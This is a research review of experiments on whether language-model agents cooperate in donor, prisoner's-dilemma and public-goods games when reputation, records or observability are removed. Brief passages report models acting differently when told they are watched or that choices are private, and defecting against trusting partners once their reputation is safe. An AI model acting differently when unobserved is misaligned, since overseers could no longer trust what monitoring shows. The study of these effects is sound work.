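The same arithmetic suggests that reputation also changed how the selfish agents behaved. The full system's 93% is well above 50%, which means many selfish agents must have cooperated, unless the others avoided them so much that they hardly played.

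However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reputation. RepuNet prompts agents to rate themselves and others on trustworthiness, competence and "pro-sociality" (their inclination to help and cooperate). Switching the system off removes these regular reminders to cooperate, along with information about other agents' reputations and the ability to choose partners based on it. A better control would let agents keep rating themselves but withhold all assessments of others.

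### A donor game over ten generations

Vallinder and Hughes ran the earlier study of reputation in a donor game, with strategies passing from one generation of agents to the next. Twelve agents played for 12 rounds in each generation. Over ten generations, average earnings rose among Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents but not among Gemini 1.5 Flash or GPT-4o agents. The Claude agents succeeded in only three of five runs. In those three, first-generation donors gave away an average of 50% to 54% of their units, compared with 44% and 47% in the other two. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that a society that starts below some threshold of generosity ends in mutual defection. When they let donors pay to reduce a recipient's holdings, Claude agents earned more, while Gemini agents punished so often that they became poorer.

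Vallinder and Hughes report no condition without behaviour records in their main text, so we can't tell from the study how much of Claude's cooperation depended on reputation. They did test a shorter record. Donors normally saw up to three past decisions: what the recipient gave in the previous round, what the recipient's partner in that round had given in the round before, and so on. When donors saw only the first of these, cooperation increased less among Claude agents, and the small increase among Gemini agents disappeared.

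The longer chain sometimes shows whether a recipient who gave little was dealing with someone who had also given little, information that the leading eight norms require. It also gives the donor a better idea of how generous everyone else is. Vallinder and Hughes can't say which kind of information mattered.

The first round of each generation comes closest to separating records from observability. The donor knows nothing about the recipient, but its gift will be visible to the next donor it meets. One Claude strategy from the first generation opened with a gift of 40%, and one from the tenth opened with 62%. For GPT-4o, the corresponding gifts were 20% and 6%. These are single examples, but they show that agents in this game could learn to be more or less generous to strangers.

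Vallinder and Hughes didn't tell their agents how many rounds there would be, which weakens Zhu and colleagues' objection that these games were finite.

### How language models judge a record

Restoring a record helps only if agents judge it sensibly. Pires, Samson and colleagues (2025), in *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*, gave 21 models 43,200 short descriptions of one person helping or refusing to help another, and asked whether the first person deserved a good or bad reputation. The prompt also included the model's earlier opinion of the other person.

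All but one model (the small Llama 2 7B) generally approved of helping good recipients and disapproved of refusing them. The models disagreed about bad recipients. Pires and colleagues placed each model's judgements among four norms that theorists have studied. They then simulated a population of 100 players to see how much cooperation each norm supports. All the players accepted the same public reputations, and helping gave the recipient five times what the helper gave up.

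| Norm | Helping a bad recipient | Refusing a bad recipient | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stern judging | Bad | Good | 0.96 |
| Simple standing | Good | Good | 0.75 |
| Image scoring | Good | Bad | 0.51 |
| Shunning | Bad | Bad | 0.24 |

Most models fell between image scoring and simple standing, and in most families the newer and larger versions were closer to simple standing. Only Llama 3.3 70B came close to stern judging. GPT-4o did worse than its position near simple standing would suggest, because it sometimes approved of refusing good recipients.

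The ranking changes when each player forms a private opinion of the others. Llama 3.3's norm then produces almost no cooperation, while Claude 3.5 Haiku's, which is close to image scoring, still produces a moderate amount. Under stern judging, two observers who disagree about a recipient also disagree about anyone who helps or refuses that recipient, so disagreements spread. Image scoring avoids this because it doesn't take the recipient's reputation into account.

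ALIGN agents are somewhere in between, since they read the same log but draw their own conclusions from it. Unlike in the simulation, an ALIGN donor that refuses a known defector has to rely on that defector to describe the refusal, because the recipient writes the only report on each donation. Zhu and colleagues tested this with two agents that always defected, praised each other and falsely criticised everyone else. With most models, the ordinary agents still earned more than the two attackers.

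Asking models to judge in a way that promotes cooperation can backfire. Pires and colleagues told several models that their judgements could affect other people's choices and that the goal was to maximise cooperation. The models then moved towards image scoring, which supports less cooperation than simple standing when reputations are public. Nearly all the models also judged people differently depending on the gender and cultural background their names suggested, though the setting of the story had a larger effect. Two agents with identical records could therefore receive different reputations if their names differed.

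## Changing partners every round and playing only once

ALIGN's agents had no lasting partners when they lost their gossip, so that experiment couldn't show how much cooperation a lasting partner would have sustained. CoopEval, by Tewolde and colleagues, makes this comparison by having agents play many rounds with the same partner, many rounds with changing partners whose records they can see, or a single game. Cooperation fell from each setting to the next, and recent models nearly always defected in the single game. Two studies from 2025 hide identities in every run, so they measure how cooperative a model is under anonymity but not how much anonymity changed its behaviour.

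### From a lasting partner to a single game

CoopEval covers six models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with its reasoning mode on and off. They play four games:

- **Prisoner's dilemma**, with the payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0 used earlier.
- **Public goods game**, with three players and a multiplier of 1.5.
- **Traveller's dilemma.** Two players each name a number from 2 to 5. If the numbers match, both players get that many points. Otherwise the player who named the lower number gets that number plus 2, and the other gets it minus 2. Two players who both name 5 get 5 each, but either could get 6 by naming 4 instead. The same reasoning leads from 4 to 3 and from 3 to 2.
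- **Trust game.** An investor decides whether to invest more money, while a trustee decides whether to share the returns. If the investor invests and the trustee shares, each gets 10. If neither cooperates, each gets 4. A trustee who keeps the returns gets 20 and leaves the investor with nothing.

Each game comes in four versions:

| Version | Partners | What the agent sees | Who can respond to its move later |
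|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition | The same throughout | Their last three rounds together | The same partner |
| Reputation, simple records | Drawn at random each round | The partner's last three rounds | Later partners |
| Reputation, detailed records | Drawn at random each round | The same, plus the earlier rounds of those the partner played, and so on | Later partners |
| Single game | One game only | No history | Nobody |

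In the first three versions, the prompt gives an 80% chance of another round after each one. The researchers actually ran a fixed 15 rounds and gave later rounds less weight, in line with the chance of reaching them.

Because the games use different payoffs, Tewolde and colleagues put the results on a common scale:

score = (average payoff − payoff if all defect) / (payoff if all cooperate − payoff if all defect).

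A score of 0 means the players earned what they would get if everyone defected, and 1 means they earned what they would get if everyone cooperated. In the prisoner's dilemma these payoffs are 1 and 2, so an average payoff of 1.77 gives a score of 0.77. The same calculation for each game gives:

| Version | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveller's dilemma | Trust | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
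| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.587 |
| Reputation, simple records | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.321 |
| Reputation, detailed records | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.227 |
| Single game | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.072 |

The scale measures earnings, and how they relate to cooperation depends on the game. In the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game, the score equals the share of cooperative moves. In the traveller's dilemma, the two players' average payoff equals the lower of the two numbers they name, so one player who names 2 brings the pair's score down to 0. In the trust game, the players earn 20 in total if the investor invests and 8 if it doesn't, so the score measures only how often investors invested, and a high score doesn't show that trustees shared anything.

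The little cooperation that remained in the single game came mostly from GPT-4o, the oldest model. It cooperated about half the time, except in the public goods game, where it contributed only about 20% of the time. If one model in six cooperated half the time and the others never did, the prisoner's dilemma score would be 0.08, close to the observed 0.10.

### What each step removes

Moving from repetition to reputation mainly weakens direct reciprocity. Agents keep their numbers, so they can recognise a partner they meet again, and a sample prompt shows two agents meeting in consecutive rounds. But an agent may not meet the same defector again soon, so punishing a defector now usually means punishing it for what it did to someone else.

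Changing partners also exposes every agent to the whole mix of models. Two cooperative agents that play each other repeatedly can sustain cooperation however badly the other pairs behave. In the reputation setting, they soon meet defectors, and if they retaliate, the retaliation appears on their own records. Tewolde and colleagues suggest that a few uncooperative agents may be enough to spoil interactions for everyone, and that free-riding may be easier to get away with when partners keep changing.

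The gap between the two versions depends on which models are in the population. In a simulation where better-earning models gradually replaced the others, the score under repetition rose from 0.587 to 0.992. The researchers couldn't run this simulation for reputation, because agents there don't play in fixed pairings whose payoffs could be compared. A population of mostly cooperative models might show a much smaller gap.

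Moving from reputation to the single game removes both the records and the future rounds in which a good record would be useful. One would expect the fall from 0.321 to 0.072 if agents are self-interested, but it doesn't show how much the records themselves contributed. To measure that, CoopEval would need another version in which agents keep changing partners for many rounds without seeing any records. ALIGN's condition without gossip comes close to this.

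### Why more detailed records did worse

Average payoffs were lower with detailed records in all four games. In theory, these records should help, because they let agents tell justified punishment from exploitation, which the leading eight norms require.

Tewolde and colleagues suggest that the extra information, or its format, made decisions harder for the models. Their prompts show detailed records as nested lists, with each past partner's history indented under the round in which that partner played. Agents also cooperated more in the prisoner's dilemma when they saw two past rounds instead of four. The score was 0.49 instead of 0.42 with simple records, and 0.54 instead of 0.41 with detailed ones.

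This explanation is a conjecture. The difference it tries to explain was large compared with the variation between runs in the trust and public goods games, but small in the other two. In the prisoner's dilemma, the researchers also varied the length of the history and the chance of another round. Detailed records did better than simple ones in two of the five combinations.

Detailed records also had a weaker theoretical advantage in the experiment than in the proof. Tewolde and colleagues prove that detailed records can support cooperation through punishments that agents would have good reason to carry out. The proof requires an unlimited history because agents must trace who was in good standing from the first round onwards. For a history of only three rounds, they prove a weaker result that applies to both kinds of record, in which agents may not have good reason to carry out the punishments.

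The models could use reputation well in a game with less temptation to defect. In the stag hunt, cooperating is the best choice for a player who expects its partner to cooperate too. Average payoffs in this game rose from 3.7 in the single game to 5.0 with simple records and 4.9 with detailed ones, slightly higher than under repetition. Detailed records therefore don't always confuse these models, although an agent that already expects others to cooperate may have little need for the record in the stag hunt.

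With simple records, the score in the prisoner's dilemma fell from 0.54 to 0.32 as the chance of another round rose from 70% to 90%. The theory of patience described earlier predicts the opposite, because a longer future should make a good reputation more valuable. The scoring method, which gives more weight to early rounds when the chance of continuing is lower, may explain part of the drop. If cooperation declines over time, that weighting produces a higher score even if agents behave the same way.

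### A cooperative record was worth less than none

In the reputation versions, models responded to their partners' records, but they cooperated most with partners who had no history. They cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round, and they defected 80% to 100% of the time against partners who had defected.

If models give newcomers the benefit of the doubt, deleting everyone's history in a test could increase cooperation at first, because every partner would look like a newcomer. An experimenter might then wrongly conclude that the agents had never cared about reputation.

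However, partners without a history appear only in the first round, when the agent has had no bad experiences yet. By the second round, it may have met a defector and become more cautious with everyone. A partner who cooperated last time may also have defected in the two rounds before that. To separate these explanations, the researchers could add new agents halfway through a game and compare how the other agents treat these newcomers and proven cooperators.

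In some games, models weren't especially cooperative even in the first round. Apart from the two versions of Gemini, they free-rode in the public goods game or named less than 5 in the traveller's dilemma between 50% and 100% of the time, before anyone had given them a reason to retaliate.

### The reasons models gave

Tewolde and colleagues had GPT-5.2 read the models' written reasoning and mark which of 15 possible justifications appeared in it. One response could contain several. Gemini without reasoning gave no explanations, so they left it out of this analysis.

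In the versions where cooperating can raise a player's own payoff, models most often justified cooperation as a way to maximise that payoff and as a good response to what others were likely to do. When they played more than one round, models also often considered how to influence other players and whether to trust them. Uncertainty about the other players' intentions came up in 58% of the reasoning under reputation, more than in any other version. Models, mostly Claude and Gemini, occasionally mentioned reciprocity under repetition, but not under reputation. Models almost never mentioned social norms or a dislike of unequal payoffs.

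Strategic cooperation should produce this pattern, but every prompt told the model to maximise its own total points. As with ALIGN's selfish prompt, the near-total defection in the single game therefore shows that models can identify when cooperation won't earn them more points, not that they lack other reasons to cooperate. GPT-5.2 classified the reasoning of all six models, including its own.

The researchers ran each combination only three times, but the experiment included more than 50,000 decisions in total. They rely on averages across many combinations, which are more dependable than any result for one model in one game. The standard errors they give for the overall averages, such as 0.14 for repetition, measure how much the four games differ, not how much the results would change if someone repeated the experiment.

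### Games that are anonymous throughout

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) hid identities in every run of a public goods game. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds, with 20 tokens each per round and a multiplier of 1.6. At the start of each round, every agent chose one of two groups. In one, members could spend tokens from a separate allowance to reward or fine one another after seeing the contributions. The other had no rewards or fines. Unlike CoopEval's prompts, these prompts did not tell agents what goal to pursue.

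Agents could see what everyone had contributed and earned in the last five rounds, but the program reshuffled the identifying numbers each round. An agent might learn that "Agent 3" had given nothing in round 6 but could not identify that agent in round 7. Reshuffling prevented agents from building lasting reputations but left some pressure to cooperate, because members of the group with sanctions saw each contribution and could punish a free-rider in the same round.

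| Model | Reasoning model | Average contribution (out of 20) | Share of contributions of 5 or less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | No | 18.7 | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | No | 14.9 | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | No | 14.3 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | No | 13.7 | 0% |
| o3-mini, high effort | Yes | 12.6 | 30% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | Yes | 11.1 | 0% |
| o3-mini, low effort | Yes | 9.3 | 7% |
| o1-preview | Yes | 9.2 | 51% |
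| o1-mini | Yes | 5.4 | 69% |

The non-reasoning models contributed an average of 15.4 tokens, compared with 9.5 for the reasoning models. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that reasoning can lead models towards free-riding. But o3-mini, the only model they tested at several levels of reasoning effort, contributed more at higher effort. The evidence is limited because o3-mini at high effort and o1-preview each ran only once. All the reasoning models also came from OpenAI, so the comparison partly reflects differences between developers.

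Some agents still cited their reputation when explaining their choices. One Llama agent wrote that giving everything might lead others to reward it. In models whose cooperation rose or stayed high, concern for reputation appeared in 8.5% of the explanations for contributions. In the two models with unstable contributions, o1-preview and o3-mini at high effort, it appeared in a third of the explanations for choosing a group. Reshuffling the numbers did not remove every benefit of looking generous, so high contributions here could still be strategic.

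Li and Shirado (2025) used shorter games with unnamed partners in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*. In their prisoner's dilemma, each player could keep 100 points or give them to a partner, who would receive 200. In their public goods game, each of four players chose whether to put 100 points into a pool, which was doubled and split equally. They compared models with and without reasoning from the same developer, running each game 100 times. The table shows how often each model cooperated.

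| Model pair | Prisoner's dilemma, without reasoning | With reasoning | Public goods, without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o1 | 95% | 16% | 96% | 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash and its Thinking version | 96% | 3% | 100% | 2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | 3% | 0% | 23% | 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, extended thinking off and on | 100% | 96% | 99% | 93% |

Cooperation was lower with reasoning in every pair, but the size of the drop varied widely. It was small for Claude, and DeepSeek-V3 rarely cooperated even without reasoning. Li and Shirado also varied how many reasoning steps GPT-4o wrote out before answering. Its cooperation in the public goods game fell from 96% with no steps to 33% with 15. This test is cleaner because the underlying model stayed the same.

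However, these games do not promise anonymity. The prompts describe future interaction as "uncertain", so a model might cooperate in case it meets the same partner again. In a ten-round version, the same four players stayed together, and each learned only how many of the others had contributed. Players could not identify a free-rider, but they could respond to the group's behaviour, as in the theories of contagious retaliation. Groups of only o1 still cooperated just 20% of the time or so. In groups with two copies of each model, GPT-4o started at about 95% cooperation and o1 at 20%, and cooperation settled below 50%.

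### A level of cooperation, not an effect of anonymity

Both studies measured how much models cooperated when they couldn't identify one another. To find the effect of anonymity, an experimenter would have to compare this with how much the same models cooperate in an otherwise identical game where they can identify one another, which neither study measured.

For example, o1-mini's average of 5.4 tokens doesn't show whether anonymity reduced its cooperation. If it had given 15 tokens with fixed agent numbers, anonymity would have removed most of its cooperation, and its generosity under fixed numbers would look strategic. Anonymity would have had no effect if it had also given 5.4 tokens with fixed numbers. The same uncertainty applies to Llama's 18.7 tokens. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues could settle this by keeping the numbers fixed in half of the runs and changing nothing else.

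Figures from another study can't fill the gap, because small differences in design change the cooperation rate so much. Li and Shirado's prisoner's dilemma has payoffs 100 times those in CoopEval, and both studies tested GPT-4o. The model cooperated 95% of the time in Li and Shirado's study and about half the time in CoopEval's single game. CoopEval told it to maximise its points, asked it to reason step by step and labelled the options with neutral codes, whereas Li and Shirado's prompt described cooperating as giving points to a partner. Any of these differences, none of which concerns reputation, could have lowered cooperation in CoopEval.

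The instruction to maximise points may also explain why CoopEval found little difference between reasoning and non-reasoning models. Qwen3-30B and Gemini without reasoning defected in the single game as consistently as the recent reasoning models. Another explanation, from Tewolde and colleagues, is that developers now train even non-reasoning models on text written by reasoning models.

### Differences between developers

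*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) is the largest of these comparisons, covering 25 models from seven developers in 38 games. In the ten games that test cooperation, the models' average cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6.

Each player in this study learns from the prompt that it will play a fixed number of rounds, usually ten, with the same partner. The prompt also lists every earlier move but doesn't name the partner's model. The study therefore measures cooperation with a lasting partner whose full record is visible. Like the anonymous studies, it has no second condition for comparison.

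Anthropic's four largest models cooperated between 69% and 72% of the time, and its smaller Haiku models did so about 40% of the time. Among OpenAI's small models, the rate fell from 50% for GPT-4o Mini to 6% for GPT-5 Mini. Google's rate rose from 8% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 57% for Gemini 3 Flash.

Some of these comparisons are between models that faced different opponents. Nine of the most capable models, including Anthropic's four largest, played only against fixed strategies such as "always defect", with one trial per combination. The other 16 also played one another, with five trials each. The gap between Haiku and the larger Claude models may therefore partly reflect whom they played. This doesn't affect the trends among OpenAI's small models and Google's Flash models, which were all in the group of 16.

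Combining the studies would be misleading, as Gemini 2.0 Flash's results show. The model cooperated 96% of the time with an unnamed partner in Li and Shirado's single prisoner's dilemma, but only 8% of the time across Affonso's repeated games. Differences in wording, games and opponents are a much more likely explanation for this gap than the effect of having a lasting partner with a visible record.

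The final round provides the most useful evidence about motives. A good record no longer has value then, but the payoffs and the model's knowledge of its partner's conduct stay the same. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than 54% of the time through round 9 and never in round 10. Its reasoning also shifted from trust and reputation to strategy and defection. This is strong evidence that its cooperation was strategic, because the comparison is between rounds of the same games.

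Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in the final round, down from 99% or more in the first. Affonso suggests that its training made cooperation a goal in itself, but acknowledges that the model may not have applied the logic of a last round. The fall since round 1 could reflect the model's habit of copying its opponents rather than strategy. Over the whole game, Opus 4.6 cooperated 93% of the time after its opponent had cooperated and 4.5% of the time after its opponent had defected. If about 59% of its opponents cooperated in round 9, this habit alone would produce a rate of 57% in round 10, even if the model ignored the approaching end of the game.

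## Telling an agent that its choice will not be recorded

An experimenter can remove the reputational benefit of cooperating in any round, not just the last, by promising the agent that nobody will learn what it chose. Reputation includes both what the agent knows about its partner and what others will learn about the agent. The promise removes only the second, which is the part that involves the agent's concern for its own image.

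In SODE, Jung and colleagues independently varied the partner's record and the visibility of the model's own choice. The models cooperated much more with partners who had good records, but only a little more when told that others would see their choice.

### Eleven scores and two notices

Each trial is a single prisoner's dilemma against a stranger, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The prompt shows the stranger's image score, from −5 to +5, and the recent moves used to calculate it. For example, a stranger who cooperated in four of its last five games has a score of +3.

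The agent then receives one of two notices. The public notice says that future opponents will see the agent's choice, and that its own score will rise by 1 if it cooperates and fall by 1 if it defects. The private notice says that the choice is anonymous and will not be recorded. The researchers spread 1,000 trials about evenly over the eleven scores and used each notice in half of the trials.

They calculated two differences between cooperation rates:

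- **Reputation gradient** = rate with high-scoring partners (+3 to +5) − rate with low-scoring partners (−5 to −3)
- **Observability effect** = rate after the public notice − rate after the private notice

| | Reputation gradient | Observability effect | Cooperation with no score, history or audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning models | 0.532 | 0.116 | 0.600 |
| Instruction-tuned models | 0.372 | 0.039 | 0.200 |

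Reasoning models cooperated 53 percentage points more often with high-scoring partners than with low-scoring ones, and about 12 points more often in public than in private. Instruction-tuned models, which answer without a long reasoning phase, cooperated only 4 points more often in public. That difference could be due to chance, and at some partner scores these models cooperated more in private.

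The last column covers trials in which the agent got the private notice and no information about its partner. A selfish agent should always defect here, but the reasoning models cooperated 60% of the time. Both rates in that column are rough because the set contained only ten such trials. These trials also had no public version, so they can't show how much an audience matters when the partner is unknown.

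All five models are small, with 7 to 12 billion parameters, and anyone can download them. The reasoning models are Qwen3-8B, a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 and Olmo-3-7B-Think. The instruction-tuned models are Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B. Jung and colleagues report only group averages for this test, so one model could account for most of the 0.116. Models in the same group can differ widely. In SODE's repeated games, for example, Qwen cooperated 53 points more with generous opponents than with exploitative ones, while Olmo cooperated only 2 points more.

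The models' goal also matters. In SODE's repeated games, the models were prompted to maximise their total score. The simplified template that the paper prints for the single-round test includes no goal, so it is unclear whether the models were told to be selfish in that test, as they were in ALIGN and CoopEval.

### What else the public notice changes

The public notice tells the agent that others will see its choice, but it also marks cooperating as the good move by attaching +1 to it and −1 to defecting. A model might then cooperate because it takes the notice as a hint about the right answer.

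A model could also mistake the reputation points for game points. Against a cooperator, cooperating and defecting would then both earn 4 points (3 + 1 and 5 − 1). Against a defector, cooperating would earn 1 (0 + 1) and defecting 0 (1 − 1). Cooperating would never be worse than defecting and would sometimes be better, so even an entirely selfish model that made this mistake would have a reason to cooperate in public. A notice that mentioned the recording but left out the points would avoid both problems.

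On the other hand, the test may understate how much a model cares about its reputation when a reputation is useful. The prompt describes a single round, and the "future opponents" never appear. A selfish model that counts only the points from this round should ignore the notice, so a small effect could come from such a model as well as from one with no interest in its image.

### Defecting on the most trusted partners

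Self-interest does not easily explain the reputation gradient. Suppose the partner cooperates with probability p. Cooperating is then worth 3p points on average, and defecting is worth 5p + (1 − p) = 4p + 1. Defecting therefore earns p + 1 more points, which ranges from 1 if the partner is certain to defect to 2 if the partner is certain to cooperate. In a single private round, a selfish agent should defect against every partner, and it gains most against those with the best records.

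The models generally cooperated more when their partner had a higher score, even when they had been told that nobody would know what they chose. They may have been rewarding good conduct or matching the move they expected from the partner, though neither would earn them anything in this game.

The one exception was at the top of the scale, where reasoning models choosing in private sometimes defected more against partners with +5 than against partners with +4. Jung and colleagues suggest that the models were exploiting highly trustworthy partners once their own reputation was safe. The direction fits the calculation above, and a private notice should reveal this sort of behaviour in a strategic agent.

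But the deviation is small, and the partners' histories also differed in length. A score made of +1s and −1s is odd after an odd number of moves and even after an even number, so partners with +4 and +5 must have made different numbers of moves. Comparing +3 with +5 after five moves each would remove this difference.

### An anonymous society

In SODE's anonymised group test, five copies of a model play ten-round matches against one another without recognising partners from earlier matches. In some groups, two of the five have instructions to be "resilient cooperators", which forgive defections and don't defect near the end. The test measures whether ordinary agents, those without these instructions, cooperate more when resilient cooperators are present.

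| Ordinary agents | Change in cooperation rate with two resilient cooperators in the group |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +0.142 |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | +0.118 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | +0.009 |
| Gemma 3 12B | −0.089 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.115 |

Jung and colleagues describe the increases as a spillover from the resilient cooperators to the rest of the group. Direct reciprocity could produce the same increases. Each ordinary agent has four partners, two of them resilient cooperators, so Qwen's 14-point rise could come from a 28-point rise with those two and no change with the other two. Separate rates for each type of partner would show whether generosity spread further.

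Llama's fall matches its behaviour in SODE's other repeated games, where generous opponents seem to have made it less cooperative. It cooperated 12 points less with them than with exploitative ones.

In the mixed group, Qwen cooperated more, and more consistently, when reminded that the best move for one round may not give the highest total score. The reminder had much less effect on Llama. Qwen's cooperation under anonymity therefore depended partly on how much attention it paid to later rounds with the same partner. The test has no version with visible identities, so it can't show how anonymity itself affected cooperation.

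### Hiding the partner's reputation

*Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* tested how a partner's reputation affects cooperation in much larger models. The models played 20 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma with a partner described as cooperative, competitive or unknown. The description supposedly came from a questionnaire, so it was a claim about the partner's character rather than a record of past moves.

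The partner was really a script that followed one of two strategies. The generous strategy always returned cooperation and often forgave defection, while the extortionate one cooperated just enough to keep the other player cooperating. The partner also had a face whose expressions followed a cooperative, neutral or competitive pattern. The older models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, each played 702 games. The newer ones, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2, each played 180. The researchers compared the models with people using data from the earlier experiment.

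Across all rounds, the newer models cooperated 61.9% of the time with partners of good reputation and 41.5% with partners of bad reputation. Every condition had the same number of games and the overall average was about 54.5%, so the rate for unknown partners must have been about 60%. Hiding a partner's reputation therefore barely reduced cooperation if the reputation was good, and raised it by about 18 points if it was bad. The models gave strangers the benefit of the doubt, like the discriminators in Nowak and Sigmund's model, so deleting the records of a well-behaved population would probably not reduce cooperation much.

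To compare how much each model relied on reputation and on the partner's actual play, the researchers calculated partial eta squared for both. This statistic is A/(A + E), where A is the variation in cooperation associated with a factor and E is the variation that no factor explains. Consistent behavior makes E small, which can be enough to make the statistic high. Dividing each value by one minus itself gives A/E. The last column below shows A/E for reputation divided by A/E for play, which cancels E.

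| | Partner's reputation | Partner's play | Variation due to reputation, as a share of that due to play |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.016 | 0.183 | 7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.166 | 0.957 | 1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.142 | 0.318 | 35% |
| GPT-4o | 0.660 | 0.717 | 77% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.385 | 0.954 | 3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.238 | 0.863 | 5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.248 | 0.685 | 15% |

In the last column, people fall in the middle for reliance on reputation. The first column makes their reliance look slight, and much lower than every model's, mainly because people varied so much. GPT-4o relied on reputation nearly as much as on its partner's play. The newer Gemini and GPT models relied far more on the partner's play than their predecessors had, while Claude relied on it heavily in both generations.

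The researchers also ran a harmony game, in which cooperating earns more whatever the partner does, so the partner's reputation is irrelevant. The older models still reacted to reputation and cooperated only about 60% of the time, so their response to it was not always based on the payoffs. The newer models always cooperated, which makes it more likely that their response to reputation in the prisoner's dilemma reflects the payoffs.

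Exact rates for unknown partners are available for the last round against generous partners. The table combines the three patterns of facial expression.

| Cooperation in round 20 | Good reputation | Unknown | Bad reputation |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 57% | 53% | 47% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 84% | 71% | 65% |
| GPT-4o | 98% | 98% | 19% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
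| Gemini 3 Flash | 87% | 67% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

GPT-4o treated unknown partners exactly like those with a good reputation, but after 19 rounds of generous play it still mostly defected on partners with a bad reputation. Gemini 3 used other cues when it had no information about a partner's reputation. It cooperated with unknown partners in 18 of 20 games when the partner's face was cooperative or neutral, and in 2 of 10 when the face was competitive. Hiding one cue may therefore only lead a model to rely on another.

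Because the prompts promised full anonymity in every game, the study can't measure image concern, but the last round still gives some evidence about motives. GPT-5.2 had cooperated with most generous partners until then. In the last round it rated a generous partner with a good reputation as likely to cooperate, at about 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1, but defected every time, so its earlier cooperation was evidently strategic. Claude Sonnet 4.6 cooperated in all 90 of its last rounds with generous partners, when it had nothing to gain from the partner or from an audience. It may have been repaying the partner's generosity, or continuing a pattern that had worked for 19 rounds.

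Six open-weight models varied more, though each played only five games per condition. Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 rarely cooperated with partners with a bad reputation, even generous ones. Kimi-VL and Llama 4 sometimes cooperated less with partners with a good reputation than with unknown partners.

### Larger and newer models

Nobody appears to have published SODE's public-or-private comparison for a large or recent model. The closest experiment is *Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents*, which tested GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 in a public goods game. Ten agents played ten rounds, and the experimenter tripled the pool. In some groups, one or two agents were programs that always contributed everything they had.

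Agents saw each member's contribution in the public condition and only the average in the anonymous one. In the baseline groups, the share of wealth that agents contributed fell by about 3 percentage points per round, and making contributions public offset this fall almost exactly. The public condition both exposed agents' own contributions and showed them more about the others', so either change could have caused the effect.

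This problem also affects the study's claim that GPT-4.1 shows a "Chameleon Effect", acting generously because it is under scrutiny. GPT-4.1 usually contributed no more than it expected others to contribute, and exceeded that amount only when contributions were public and two of the ten members always gave everything. But GPT-4.1 could see those two members' individual contributions only in the public condition, so it may have been following their example.

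In a follow-up round, the researchers put each agent in a one-off game with nine strangers and no contribution history. GPT-4.1 generally gave little, but it gave more if it had come from a public group with two constant givers. This counts against the scrutiny explanation, because generosity that was only for show should have disappeared once there was no audience.

Other studies of larger models vary something close to observability. In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*, Seyedin, Yun and colleagues (2026) tested six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 3, in a public goods game with an elected manager who could fine members. When they made the fines anonymous, most models broke more of their promises about how much they would contribute. GPT-4o's rate rose from 0% to 2.4%, while DeepSeek-V3 stayed honest. Anonymity hid information about punishment, but it gave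 contributors no privacy because the manager could still see every contribution.

*AI Knows When It's Being Watched* (2026) found that models used a more varied vocabulary when told that university researchers were monitoring them than when told that they were in an isolated, unmonitored environment. What models are told about observation can therefore change what they write, whether or not they believe it. However, the paper did not measure cooperation, and a researcher reading the output is a different audience from a future partner who could withhold help.

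The newest models have been tested only on how they respond to a partner's reputation. In *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, GPT-6 Astra gave a generous outsider about 7.5 points more out of 10 than a stingy insider, and Claude Opus 5.5 gave the outsider about 4 points more.

In the same study, after a member of an agent's group was caught cheating, the agent could give up a point to disavow that member publicly. For 14 of 15 OpenAI models, at least 96% of agents did so. Among the Claude models, all Haiku 4.5 agents did so, compared with 12% for Sonnet 5.5 and none for Opus 5.5. Agents might disavow a cheater to protect their own standing or to punish the cheater. Making the disavowal private would help distinguish these motives, because an agent concerned only with its image would then have no reason to give up the point.

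## Human behaviour under anonymity, compared with the agents

Researchers hid human players' identities, records and choices long before they ran similar tests on language models. People usually gave less under these conditions, but seldom stopped giving. In the experiment that best isolates the effect of a donor's own reputation, helping fell by half. Changing partners every round had no consistent effect, and the evidence on hiding choices from the experimenter is mixed. Some language models react much more strongly than people, while others hardly react at all. Few of these comparisons are fair, however, because the models often had different instructions, stakes or payoffs from the human players.

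### Donors who see a record

In *Cooperation through image scoring in humans*, Wedekind and Milinski (2000) tested Nowak and Sigmund's image-scoring model in an experiment with 79 people. Donors saw a recipient's score before deciding whether to give money. The same two people never met with their roles reversed, so recipients could not repay donors directly. Donors gave more readily to recipients with higher scores.

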